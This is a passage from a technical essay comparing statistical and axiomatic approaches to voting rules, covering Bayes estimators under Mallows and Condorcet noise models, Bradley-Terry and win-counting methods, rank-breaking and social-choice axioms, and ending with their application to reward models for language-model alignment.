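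Condorcet's example with sixty voters illustrates these limits. In it, alternative a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, since each alternative has one win. Alternative b has the smallest defeat, so it wins under the top loss. It also wins under the Borda loss at every φ between 0 and 1, because it has both the smallest defeat and the largest win. It is also first in the Kemeny ranking.

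At the other extreme, all these rules approach the Borda count. If φ = 1 − ε for a very small ε, then 1/(1 + φ^w) is about 1/2 + εw/4. Whether one adds or multiplies these numbers, the alternative with the largest total margin wins, and on complete ballots that is the Borda winner. Xia proves the limit for the Borda loss, and the same approximation gives it for the top loss in both models. It also explains Young's remark that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best alternative more reliably than the majority does. When single comparisons are very noisy, it helps to add up many of them, including those against weak opponents. The old dispute between Condorcet and Borda therefore depends partly on how accurate the voters are, which neither rule takes into account.

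### A guarantee that needs no prior

Every rule so far has used a uniform prior, but Xia shows that some of them can also be justified without one. For a given truth and number of voters, a rule's average loss is taken over all the profiles that this truth could produce. A rule is minimax if its largest average loss across all truths is no greater than that of any other rule, including rules that choose at random.

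The Bayes estimator with a uniform prior is minimax for every number of voters under the theorem's two conditions, neutrality and connectivity. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives consistently in the truth, the ballots and the decision changes neither the probability of the ballots nor the loss. Connectivity means that for any two possible truths, some renaming turns one into the other.

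By connectivity, for any two truths, some renaming turns the first into the second. It also turns each profile into one that is as probable under the second truth as the original is under the first, and the rule's decision into its decision for the new profile, with the same loss. The rule's expected loss is therefore the same under every truth. If another rule had a smaller worst-case expected loss, its expected loss would be smaller under every truth, and so also on average over the uniform prior. That is impossible, because the Bayes estimator minimizes this average.

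In the Mallows model, renaming the alternatives can turn any ranking into any other, so the theorem covers both the top loss and the Borda loss. Xia writes that it also covers the Condorcet noise model, but this is wrong for three or more alternatives, because no renaming turns a ranking into a cycle. Under the top loss, every rule is minimax in that model anyway. Some possible truths have no best alternative, and every decision then has a loss of 1, so all rules have the same worst case.

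Xia also gives an example in which connectivity fails and so does the guarantee. There are two alternatives, and φ is either 0.6 or 0.7. If φ is 0.6, the group loses 1 by choosing the worse alternative, but if φ is 0.7, it loses 1 by choosing the better one. After a single vote, the Bayes estimator chooses the alternative the voter prefers. When φ is 0.7, the voter prefers the better alternative with probability 1/1.7, so the expected loss is 0.59. Declaring both alternatives joint winners would give a loss of exactly 0.5, whichever alternative is better and whichever value φ has. The loss function is contrived, but the example shows that a neutral model and a uniform prior are not enough for the guarantee. In the Mallows model, the guarantee also assumes that φ is known.

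### Random utility models

The 2014 paper left random utility models for future work, but the definitions carry over easily. In these models the truth is a set of scores, a prior and the ballots give a posterior over those scores, and the group chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss. The posterior usually has no simple formula, but a computer can draw thousands of sets of scores from it and average each decision's loss over the draws.

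A natural loss is the gap between the highest score and the winner's score. The highest score doesn't depend on the decision, so the expected gap is smallest for the alternative with the highest posterior mean score. The second view also sorts by estimated average utility, but it uses the best-fitting scores instead of the posterior means. The two can give different orders when some alternatives have few comparisons.

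If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the choice of loss matters much less under Bradley-Terry than in the Condorcet noise model. In the five-voter likelihood, B's strength has a higher exponent than A's (7 wins against 6), and the denominator stays the same if A and B swap strengths. So if the prior treats the alternatives alike, any set of strengths in which B is stronger than A has a higher posterior density than the same set with those two strengths swapped. B is therefore more likely than A to be best, has a higher expected score, and has fewer alternatives above it on average. B, the Borda winner, minimises expected loss for any loss function that treats the alternatives alike and never penalises a stronger winner, and the calculation doesn't require a noise level.

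When schedules are unequal, the choice of loss function matters again. Suppose a club wants to send one of two players, X and Y, against a fixed rival. X has won all 3 of their games against the rival, and Y has won 80 of 100. Under a uniform prior on each player's true win rate p against the rival, the posterior density is proportional to p³ for X and to p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰ for Y.

| | X, 3 wins in 3 | Y, 80 wins in 100 |
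|---|---|---|
| maximum likelihood estimate of the win rate | 100% | 80% |
| posterior mean | 80% | 79% |
| chance of being the better player | 60% | 40% |
| chance that the true win rate is below 70% | 24% | 1.4% |

If the club wants the player more likely to be better, it should choose X. If it wants to win one game, the two are almost equally good choices. But if it mainly needs to avoid a player whose true win rate is below 70%, say because it is about to sign a long contract, it should choose Y. Y is far less likely to fall below that rate, though the club couldn't tell this from the point estimates alone.

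Michel Truchon and co-workers had already studied expected-utility rules under a logistic model of voters' errors before 2014, as Pivato notes. Xia's 2016 paper cites a 2015 method by Hughes, Hwang and Xia that uses random sampling to compute optimal Bayesian decisions from ranking data. *Learning and Decision-Making from Rank Data* (Xia, 2019) surveys random utility models, Mallows-type models, ways of choosing which preferences to ask about, and Bayes estimators as rules for group decisions.

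Much practical work still learns preferences and chooses a winner in separate steps. *Group decision makings from partial preferences* (Liu, 2023), for example, first learns the missing parts of incomplete preferences and then aggregates the results into a winner. This is convenient, but if the second step receives only the best estimates, it can't account for whether they are based on three games or a hundred. A decision theorist would want to pass on the uncertainty too.

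### Are the prior, the noise level and the loss arbitrary?

Critics can object that this approach replaces one disputed choice, the voting rule, with three others. The objection has some force against all three, though not equally.

The prior can matter a lot when data are scarce. In the example with X and Y, a prior worth one extra win and one extra loss for each player makes extreme win rates less likely and lowers the chance that X is the better player from 60% to 37%. The choice under the contract loss does not change, since the chance that X's true rate is below 70% rises to 42%. The choice of prior is less of a concern for the Mallows model, where Xia's theorem shows that the uniform prior also gives the best worst case. Wald's theory also allows a group to do without a prior and minimise the largest expected loss or the largest regret. Azari Soufiani and colleagues list both options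 as future work.

The simple product formula depends on the uniform prior, which isn't neutral. In the Condorcet noise model, this prior gives equal probability to every set of verdicts, and with four or more alternatives most of these sets are cyclic. With three alternatives, the prior probability that a best one exists is 75%. With ten, it is 2%, and the prior probability that the truth is a consistent ranking is about one in ten million. Anyone who believes that there is a true ranking should find this prior very hard to accept.

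The noise level φ is easier to defend because it is a claim about voters that can be tested against evidence. A group can estimate φ from earlier votes whose correct answers later became known, or put a prior on it and average over it. With a uniform prior on φ between 0 and 1, the Mallows model gives A a 52% chance of being best in the five-voter example and B a 39% chance. A also has a slightly smaller expected Borda loss, so the disagreement at φ = 0.6 disappears. For some rules, the group does not have to know the noise level. In Pivato's approval voting example, the candidate with the most ticks is the best choice for any error rate below one half. Pivato shows that this holds much more widely for rules that add up voters' scores, as long as a higher total score means a higher expected quality.

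The usual reply to objections about the loss is that every voting rule assumes one. A group that elects the top of the Kemeny ranking because it is the most probable ranking has accepted a loss under which every imperfect ranking is equally bad, even if nobody said so. Stating the loss lets people argue about it, which they should do before the votes come in. Otherwise, at φ = 0.6, where the winner depends on the loss, whoever chooses the loss can also choose the winner.

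Xia gives an extreme example of how much can depend on the choice of loss. In this model, the truth is a single decisive comparison, in which one alternative is better than another, and a ballot that gets this comparison wrong is φ times as probable as one that gets it right. One loss is 1 for electing the loser of the decisive comparison, and another is 1 for electing anyone but its winner. Both aims sound reasonable and are easy to confuse, but they lead to different decisions for the five voters at φ = 0.5. A is the loser with probability 14% and B with probability 16%, so electing A gives the smaller expected loss under the first. B is the winner with probability 63% and A with probability 28%, so electing B gives the smaller expected loss under the second.

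Even with this much freedom, the framework cannot justify every voting rule if voters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Xia proves that several familiar rules, including one that elects the alternative with the mildest worst defeat, are not the Bayes estimator for any such model and loss with a uniform prior and finitely many possible truths. But Pivato cites Conitzer and Sandholm's result that any voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator if errors may be correlated in arbitrary ways. Pivato advises describing the voters' situation first and accepting whatever rule follows, instead of inventing a situation to suit a favourite rule.

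Independence is probably the weakest of the assumptions. If the three voters who ranked A first in the five-voter example had all copied the same review, their ballots would provide only as much evidence as one. That would leave one ballot for A, B, C and two for B, C, A, making B both the Condorcet winner and the most likely to be best at every φ. Choosing a different loss would not correct for counting one opinion three times. Pivato also points out that the calculations assume honest ballots, and that even voters who share an aim may have reason to misreport their beliefs.

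## Fourth view: count wins and assume little about the noise

A fourth group tries to avoid assuming a noise model, because no choice of loss can correct for a wrong one. They rank alternatives by the number of comparisons each has won. They think this ranking estimates something useful whatever the noise looks like, and loses little accuracy even when a model such as Bradley-Terry is true.

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, define an alternative's score as its probability of beating a random opponent. The score τ(i) is the average, over all other alternatives j, of the probability p(ij) that i beats j. The definition assumes nothing about how the probabilities for different pairs are related. If every pair meets equally often, each alternative's share of wins converges to its τ, so with enough data,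 ranking by total wins gives the order of the scores. On complete ballots, ranking by total wins is the Borda count.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

It is less clear that τ is the right thing to estimate. Suppose the shares in the five-voter example were the true probabilities, so that A beats B and C 60% of the time each and B always beats C. Then τ is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, so B ranks first even though A usually beats B. Collecting more ballots would make B more likely to come first when we count wins.

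Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. Davidson and Solomon (1972), in *A Bayesian Approach to Paired Comparison Experimentation*, distinguish it from a weaker condition. Suppose a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. The five voters' shares satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one, which would require A to beat C every time. (Five ballots are too few to show that the underlying probabilities violate it.)

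The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong condition, and so does Thurstone's model with equal variances. In both, the probability that a beats b is F(u(a) − u(b)), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then u(a) − u(b) and u(b) − u(c) are both at least zero. Their sum, u(a) − u(c), is therefore at least as large as either one. Since F is increasing, a beats c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c.

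Thurstone's model can violate the condition if the variances differ. Suppose a, b and c have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. Then a beats b 54% of the time and b beats c 76% of the time, but a beats c only 58% of the time. Sorting by average utility puts a first, but counting wins puts b first, because b has a τ of 0.61 and a has a τ of 0.56.

When strong stochastic transitivity holds, the τ scores agree with the underlying order. Let a be above b in that order, and take any third alternative c. If c is below both, the condition implies that a beats c at least as often as b does. If c is above both, it implies that c beats b at least as often as c beats a. If c is between them, a beats c at least half the time and b beats c at most half the time. So a does at least as well as b against every opponent, and τ(a) is at least τ(b). This argument doesn't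 use the shape of F, so we can rank alternatives by counting wins without knowing F.

### When win totals contain all the evidence

In 1963, Bühlmann and Huber showed that ranking by wins is at least as good as any other rule that treats all alternatives alike, whatever the true strengths, if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Davidson and Solomon state the result for tournaments in which every pair meets equally often, and for loss functions with two properties: renaming the alternatives doesn't change the loss, and swapping two alternatives into the wrong order never reduces it.

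The "if" part rests on the symmetry that made B the best single winner under Bradley-Terry in the third view. By the same argument, if a ranking puts one alternative above another that has more wins, swapping the two makes the ranking better or leaves it equally good. Davidson and Solomon prove a Bayesian version for whole rankings, using a prior in the form of imaginary earlier comparisons. If every pair has the same number of real plus imaginary comparisons, ranking by real plus imaginary wins minimises expected loss.

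The link in the other direction comes from reversing a cycle, which, as in the first view, leaves every win total unchanged. Suppose the results include a win for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. Reversing all three changes the probability of the results by the factor

p(ba) p(cb) p(ac) / [ p(ab) p(bc) p(ca) ].

If the totals contain all the evidence about the strengths, this factor cannot depend on the strengths. It equals 1 when the three alternatives are equally strong, so it must always equal 1. Rearranging gives

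p(ab)/p(ba) × p(bc)/p(cb) = p(ac)/p(ca).

This is Good's rule that odds multiply, from which the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

Under other models, the direction of a cycle is evidence about the true order, and counting wins discards it. Suppose the true order is a, b, c and voters judge each pair correctly with probability 2/3, independently of the other pairs. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires two correct judgments and one error, so its probability is 4/27. The reverse cycle requires one correct judgment and two errors, so its probability is 2/27. Each alternative has one win in both cycles.

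### Finding the top k alternatives

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons are needed to find the k alternatives with the highest τ by counting wins. They call the method Copeland's, but it counts every comparison won, whereas Copeland's rule counts pairwise majorities. Each pair has the same number of chances to be compared, with the same probability of a comparison each time. All results are independent, and the probabilities p(ij) can take any values, including ones that produce cycles.

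Let n be the number of alternatives, N the average number of comparisons per alternative, and Δ the gap in τ between the alternatives ranked k and k + 1. Counting finds exactly the right k alternatives, with probability at least 1 − n⁻¹⁴, if

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / N).

The proof compares an alternative a that belongs in the top k with an alternative b that doesn't. The expected lead of a over b is at least NΔ wins, with variance at most about 2N. Bernstein's inequality for sums of independent variables then shows that b has at least as many wins as a with probability at most n⁻¹⁶. There are fewer than n² such pairs, so the chance of any mistake is at most n⁻¹⁴.

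No method can do much better in the worst case. If the gap is only a seventh of √(log n / N), every method fails at least one time in seven for some set of probabilities. This result requires at least seven alternatives, and enough comparisons that few alternatives go without any. In the hard case, k − 1 alternatives are known to be strong, and one more, whose identity is unknown, is equally strong. Strong alternatives beat weak ones slightly more than half the time, and all other pairs are evenly matched. This is a Bradley-Terry model with two levels of strength, so knowing that the Bradley-Terry model is true would not help.

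The constants are loose. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,100 in the number of comparisons. With 100 alternatives and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 29,500 comparisons per alternative, while the impossibility result applies only below about 9. A normal approximation suggests that roughly 800 comparisons per alternative would keep the chance of any mistake below 10%. A group that can tolerate h wrong choices among its k needs fewer comparisons, because the number required then depends on the larger gap between the alternatives ranked k − h and k + h + 1.

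Shah and Wainwright also compare counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm that Chen and Suh designed for Bradley-Terry data. In simulations with 500 alternatives, both methods found the top 125 without error under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. When the data came from other models, such as a mixture of two groups with opposite preferences, counting still made no errors, but Spectral MLE often failed. Counting was also about 100,000 times faster.

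These simulations are weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than they look. Every pair was compared equally often, so an exact maximum-likelihood fit, where a finite one exists, would also have ranked the alternatives by wins, and the errors come from the particular algorithm used. They also defined the correct answer by τ, the quantity that counting wins estimates.

The paper's three experiments with online workers are fairer because their questions had objective answers: which two cities are farther apart, which piano key is higher and which text has more spelling mistakes. The workers were wrong 17%, 20% and 40% of the time. Counting identified the top quarter more accurately than Spectral MLE in all three, although the largest task had only 16 alternatives and 408 comparisons.

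### Where a model would help

Counting wins is nearly optimal in the worst case, but it wastes a lot of data if, as Condorcet assumed, voters are equally likely to judge any pair correctly. Suppose 100 alternatives have a true ranking, voters judge every pair correctly 75% of the time, and each pair receives 25 votes. For two neighbours in the ranking, the majority of their 25 direct votes is right 99.7% of the time, but their win totals put them in the right order only about 66% of the time. The two have identical chances against each of the other 98 alternatives, so those 4,900 comparisons add only noise to the difference between their totals.

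Even so, a ranking by wins has at most five times as many disagreements with the votes as the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest. The blog post *Ranking By Wins* (2005) describes this result, which is due to Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra. For the five voters, the ranking by wins has 5 disagreements and the Kemeny ranking has 4.

Heckel and colleagues study the case where the organisers can choose each comparison after seeing the earlier results. They prove that assuming a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The result covers models in which a known continuous curve turns score differences into probabilities, which excludes Condorcet's model, where every pair is equally hard to judge.

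When the stronger alternative almost always wins, it can take far fewer comparisons to rank the alternatives than counting wins requires. If there were no upsets, one could rank 1,000 alternatives by inserting them into a list one at a time, comparing each new one first with the middle alternative, then with the middle of the correct half, and so on. This takes fewer than 9,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair once to count wins takes 499,500.

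### Splitting full rankings into pairs

Counting wins on ballots that rank many alternatives first requires splitting each ballot into pairs, which is called rank-breaking. A full breaking uses every pair. Other breakings use only the pairs in certain positions, such as the first alternative against all the rest, or each alternative against the next one down.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examines which breakings give consistent estimates of Plackett-Luce strengths, meaning estimates that converge to the true values as the number of ballots grows. It fits the strengths to the pairs with the same balance equations as Rank Centrality. A breaking is consistent if, among the ballots on which it uses the pair i and j, the odds that i is ahead are γ(i)/γ(j). The full breaking is consistent because pairs in the Plackett-Luce model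 follow Bradley-Terry. A breaking that uses only adjacent positions is consistent only if all the strengths are equal.

For example, suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so the odds that A is ahead of C should be 4 to 1. Adjacent breaking ignores the pair A and C whenever B is between them. The ballot A, B, C has probability 40/105 and C, B, A only 5/105, so the ignored ballots favour A over C by 8 to 1. Among the remaining ballots, the odds are only 2.75 to 1, and collecting more ballots doesn't correct this.

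*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) completes the classification. For Plackett-Luce, a breaking is consistent exactly when it compares each of one or more chosen positions with every position below it. If each alternative's noise is symmetric around its average and can take any value, only the full breaking is consistent, as with normal noise.

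The pairs from one ballot are not independent, but Han and Xu show that the full breaking still works. Each pair has the right expected frequency, which is all that convergence requires.

In simulations with 10 alternatives and up to 1,000 ballots, the 2013 method with full breaking matched Hunter's algorithm on squared error in the estimated strengths and usually ordered the alternatives slightly better. Hunter's algorithm did better on the sushi rankings, but the researchers had used its output on all 5,000 ballots as the correct answer.

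Two consistent breakings can disagree on a small profile. For the five voters, the full breaking puts B first, but comparing only the top alternative with the rest puts A first, because A has three first places and B has two. If the ballots came from a Plackett-Luce model, the two breakings would agree given enough ballots. A disagreement that persists over thousands of ballots is therefore evidence against the model.

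### Unequal and selective schedules

Counting works worst when some pairs meet more often than others, and collecting more data on the same schedule doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, B had a higher win rate than A because it won many comparisons against a weak opponent, C, although A won 20 of its 30 comparisons with B. Davidson and Solomon call ranking by wins "obviously inappropriate" when the schedule is unbalanced, and Shah and Wainwright leave schedules that include only certain pairs as an open problem.

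The cleanest remedy is to control which alternatives are compared. The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues repeatedly compares each unplaced alternative with a random opponent until the alternative's confidence interval shows which group it belongs to. It counts each result only towards the score of the alternative whose turn it was, because the opponent does not face a random sample of alternatives. Once the algorithm has placed an alternative, that alternative meets only those that are still hard to place.

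If the data already exist and every pair has met, one can compute each item's win rate against each opponent and average those rates. Suppose A had also played C ten times and won nine. A's overall win rate would be 29 out of 40, or 73%, still below B's 76%. But A's average over its two opponents would be 78%, and B's would be 57%. The drawback is that a pair compared ten times counts as much as a pair compared three hundred times.

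If A and C have never met, counting has no results to average for that pair. Fang and colleagues point out that counting methods, including weighted ones, don't use indirect comparisons. Strong stochastic transitivity can sometimes bound the missing probability without a full model. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, it implies that A beats C at least 80% of the time. A's average win probability, τ, is therefore at least 0.73, against 0.57 for B, so A ranks first whatever the exact shape of the curve.

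This doesn't always settle the order. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats d 60% of the time, and c beats d 90% of the time, with no other comparisons. Under strong stochastic transitivity, either a or c could be stronger. Under Bradley-Terry, a beats d with odds of 2.25 to 1 and c beats d with odds of 9 to 1, so c beats a with odds of 4 to 1. Ranking c above a depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply. Firth's effective number of matches also corrects for the schedule, but it needs a win probability for every match, which again requires a model.

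Selective schedules can also make even a single pair's win rate misleading, as when a boxer accepts fights against a certain rival only when that rival is injured. Neither averaging by pair nor a standard Bradley-Terry fit corrects this. Fang and colleagues note that such cases require a joint model of who meets whom and who wins, which assumes much more about the data than counting was meant to.

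## Fifth view: require the rule to satisfy voting axioms

The first four views judge a voting rule by how well it estimates something, such as a strength, a true ranking or an average chance of winning. Social choice theorists who follow the economist Kenneth Arrow start instead with the voters, who have to accept the result even though they never agreed to a noise model and may not think that anybody made an error. On this view, the rule must satisfy axioms, which are conditions that make sense to voters who know no statistics, and it must satisfy them on every profile, whatever model is true.

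*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) discusses a research team that asked online workers which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry model to them. A kidney exchange algorithm could then use the model's scores to give some patients priority. The model describes one person with an imprecise sense of the patients' claims, but the answers came from many people. Noothigattu and colleagues call the pooling a leap of faith and argue that it makes the axioms especially important, because a method that satisfies them is less likely to give absurd results when its model is wrong.

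### The axioms

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if two alternatives swap names on every ballot, they also swap places in the result.
- Monotonicity: if a winner moves up on some ballots and nothing else changes, it still wins.
- Pareto efficiency: if every voter ranks a above b, the result does too.
- Majority criterion: an alternative that more than half of the voters put first is the only winner.
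- Condorcet criterion: if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only winner.
- Consistency: if two groups vote separately and some alternatives win in both, exactly those alternatives win when the groups merge their ballots.

In the five-voter example, the majority criterion and the Condorcet criterion both require A to win. The Borda count and sorting by Bradley-Terry score elect B, so they violate both.

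In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue for a further axiom, that adding a near-copy of one alternative, which theorists call a clone, should not change how the others fare. This matters for language models because their sampled responses often include several paraphrases of one answer. In the five-voter example, every voter ranks C immediately below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, yet B wins the Borda count only because C is on the ballot.

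### Consistency conflicts with the Condorcet criterion

No rule for three or more alternatives can satisfy every axiom on the list. Suppose six more people join the five voters: two rank B, A, C, two rank A, C, B, and two rank C, B, A. The majorities among these six form a cycle. Replacing B by A, A by C and C by B on every ballot gives the same six ballots, so an anonymous and neutral rule must produce a three-way tie. If the rule elects A for the original five, consistency requires it to elect A for all eleven. But the six new voters prefer B to A by 4 to 2, so B now beats A by 6 to 5. B also beats C by 7 to 4, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

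So anyone who wants anonymity and neutrality must give up either consistency or the Condorcet criterion. Noothigattu and colleagues note that consistency leads to scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, as the Borda count does. The Kemeny ranking puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, so a rule that elects its top alternative violates consistency.

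### Which common rules are maximum likelihood estimators

A statistical argument also supports consistency. If voters err independently, the probability of the merged ballots is the product of the two groups' probabilities, so a possible truth that maximises both also maximises the product. Conitzer and Sandholm use this to show that if a rule gives two groups the same outcome but the merged group a different one, it cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator for any model in which errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

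They applied this test to common rules, once with a single winner as the outcome and once with a whole ranking.

| rule | maximum likelihood for a winner | maximum likelihood for a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| scoring rules, such as Borda or most first places | yes | yes |
| single transferable vote | no | yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | no | no |

The single transferable vote repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places. Bucklin's rule finds the smallest k for which some alternative is among the top k on a majority of ballots, and elects that alternative. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

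Conitzer and Sandholm show that the single transferable vote fails the test for winners, using two groups of thirteen voters each. In the first group, six voters put b first, four put a first, and three rank c, a, b. Alternative c drops out, its votes go to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. The second group is the same with b and c swapped, so a wins again. In the merged group, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a drops out first.

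They construct a suitable noise model for scoring rules. If w is the best alternative, a ballot that gives s points to w has probability proportional to 2ˢ. With Borda points, the five ballots together have relative probability 2⁶ if A is best, 2⁷ if B is best and 2² if C is best, so the most probable winner is B, the Borda winner.

Having such a model does not by itself justify a rule. For plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, the same construction assumes that voters are as likely to rank the best alternative last as second. Few people would believe that of real voters. Conitzer and Sandholm see exposing such assumptions as a use of their method, since anyone who rejects an assumption can change the model and derive a better rule.

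### Kemeny and the two Bayes estimators

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared three ways to choose a winner. The first elects the top alternative in the Kemeny ranking. The other two assume a uniform prior and elect the alternative most likely to be best, one under the Mallows model and the other under the Condorcet noise model.

| | Kemeny | Bayes estimator, Mallows model | Bayes estimator, Condorcet noise model |
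|---|---|---|---|
| anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
| majority and Condorcet criteria | yes | no | no |
| consistency | no | no | no |
| computation | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| smallest expected loss under its own model | no | yes | yes |

The Bayes estimators can violate consistency because they add up the probabilities of all the truths in which an alternative is best, rather than selecting the single most probable truth. An alternative can have the largest sum in each of two groups but not in the merged group.

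The entry "no" for the majority and Condorcet criteria does not show that the result depends on the noise level φ. For the Mallows model, the 2014 paper proves a violation when φ is above 1/√2, about 0.71, and there are enough alternatives. It leaves lower values open. One of its footnotes reverses the inequality to φ below 1/√2, an error that Xia points out.

Xia also gives the exact answer. With m alternatives, the Mallows estimator satisfies the Condorcet criterion if and only if

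φ(1 − φ^(m−1)) / (1 − φ) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the sum φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1), which comes from comparing rankings. Let a be the Condorcet winner and b any rival, and fix an order for the other alternatives. There are m − 1 rankings that put b first and keep this order, one for each place that a can occupy. We compare them with the ranking that puts a first, keeps the same order and inserts b where that gives the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A ranking with b first and a in place i has at least i − 1 more disagreements than this one, because a beats each of the i − 1 alternatives above it by at least one vote. Together, the rankings with b first therefore have at most φ + φ² + … + φ^(m−1) times the probability of the ranking with a first. If that sum is at most 1, b cannot be more likely than a to be best.

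The bound is tight because a might beat every rival by a single vote while b beats all the others by a huge margin. The five-voter example has this pattern on a small scale. B's margin over C is only 5, so B overtakes A only when φ is above 0.682. If eleven voters rank A, B, C and ten rank B, C, A, that margin is 21, and the threshold falls almost to 0.618, the limit for three alternatives.

Similar reasoning gives thresholds for the Condorcet noise model. Under the top loss, where only electing the best alternative counts as a success, the condition is φ(1 + φ)^(m−2) ≤ 1. Under the Borda loss, which counts the alternatives above the winner in the true ranking, Xia proves that the condition is φ ≤ 1/(m − 1).

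| largest φ at which the Condorcet winner always wins | 3 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows model, top loss | 0.618 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| Condorcet noise model, top loss | 0.618 | 0.380 | 0.213 |
| Condorcet noise model, Borda loss | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.111 |

In the Mallows model, the threshold never falls below 0.5, so the estimator satisfies the Condorcet criterion for any number of alternatives if voters order neighbouring alternatives correctly at least two-thirds of the time. Below its own threshold, the rule for the Borda loss satisfies every axiom that Xia studies except a stricter version of the Condorcet criterion. But with ten alternatives, staying below this threshold requires voters to judge each pair correctly 90% of the time.

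### The strict Condorcet criterion

A weak Condorcet winner is an alternative that loses to no other, although it may tie. The strict Condorcet criterion requires the winners to be exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever any exist. Xia proves that, with at least three alternatives, no Bayes estimator satisfies this criterion for models with independent votes, finitely many possible truths and a uniform prior.

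The proof starts by supposing that some Bayes estimator satisfies the criterion. If a and b tie with each other and beat every other alternative, both must win, so they must have the same expected loss. Copying every ballot many times leaves the majorities unchanged but concentrates the posterior on the most probable truths. The expected losses can stay equal for any number of copies only if a and b have the same total loss over each set of equally probable truths. Xia uses this to show that a and b must have equal expected losses on every profile where they tie head to head, even if other alternatives beat them.

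Suppose there are two voters, one who ranks a, c, b and one who ranks b, a, c. Then a ties with b, and b ties with c, so all three have the same expected loss and the estimator must elect all three. But both voters rank a above c, so c is not a weak Condorcet winner and must not win. The contradiction arises because ties between alternatives in a vote, unlike equalities of expected loss, are not always transitive.

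This result is less damaging to statistical rules than it sounds. With an odd number of complete ballots, no two alternatives can tie, so the strict criterion adds no requirement to the ordinary one.

### Fitted random utility models

Noothigattu and colleagues ask the same questions about scores fitted to pairwise comparisons. They consider models, such as Bradley-Terry, in which the chance that a beats b rises with a's score minus b's. A dataset of comparisons may not contain whole ballots, so they adapt the axioms.

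Their version of Pareto efficiency applies when a has beaten b more often than it has lost to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other opponent. The fit then never ranks b above a, because swapping their scores would increase the likelihood. A strong form of monotonicity also holds for log-concave curves such as the logistic and the normal. Another win for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other alternative, and never raises b's. Monotonicity was much harder to prove than Pareto efficiency because one extra result can shift all the scores. In one of their simulations, adding wins for b over c reversed the order of a and d.

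The other two axioms fail. Pairwise majority consistency extends the Condorcet criterion to rankings. If the majorities put all the alternatives in one order without a cycle, the result must be that order. In the paper's counterexample, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. As in the five-voter example, b's large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majorities at random, the Bradley-Terry order differed from the majority order 16.6% of the time. With equally many comparisons per pair, the exact share is one-sixth. This figure does not predict how often the orders differ in practice, because real majorities are not random.

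Consistency can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. A Bradley-Terry fit to either dataset alone ranks a above c. A fit to the combined data ranks c above a, because c's large margin over b and b's large margin over a outweigh a's 12 to 8 record against c. Noothigattu and colleagues find this behaviour sensible, and that seems right. If every pair has the same number of comparisons within each dataset, a Bradley-Terry fit cannot violate consistency, because it ranks alternatives by total wins, and the totals add up across datasets.

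### Rewards that are linear in features

The reward models used to train language models compute each response's score from its features, so the scores can't be chosen freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each person's ranking also comes from some set of weights. It proves that fitting the common weights by minimising a convex training loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto efficiency. The Pareto failure is more surprising, because a Bradley-Terry fit with freely chosen scores never reverses a unanimous preference when ballots are complete. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem still holds with the correct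 value.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four responses are enough. Suppose responses a, b, c and d have these scores for detail and accuracy.

| response | detail | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.01 |

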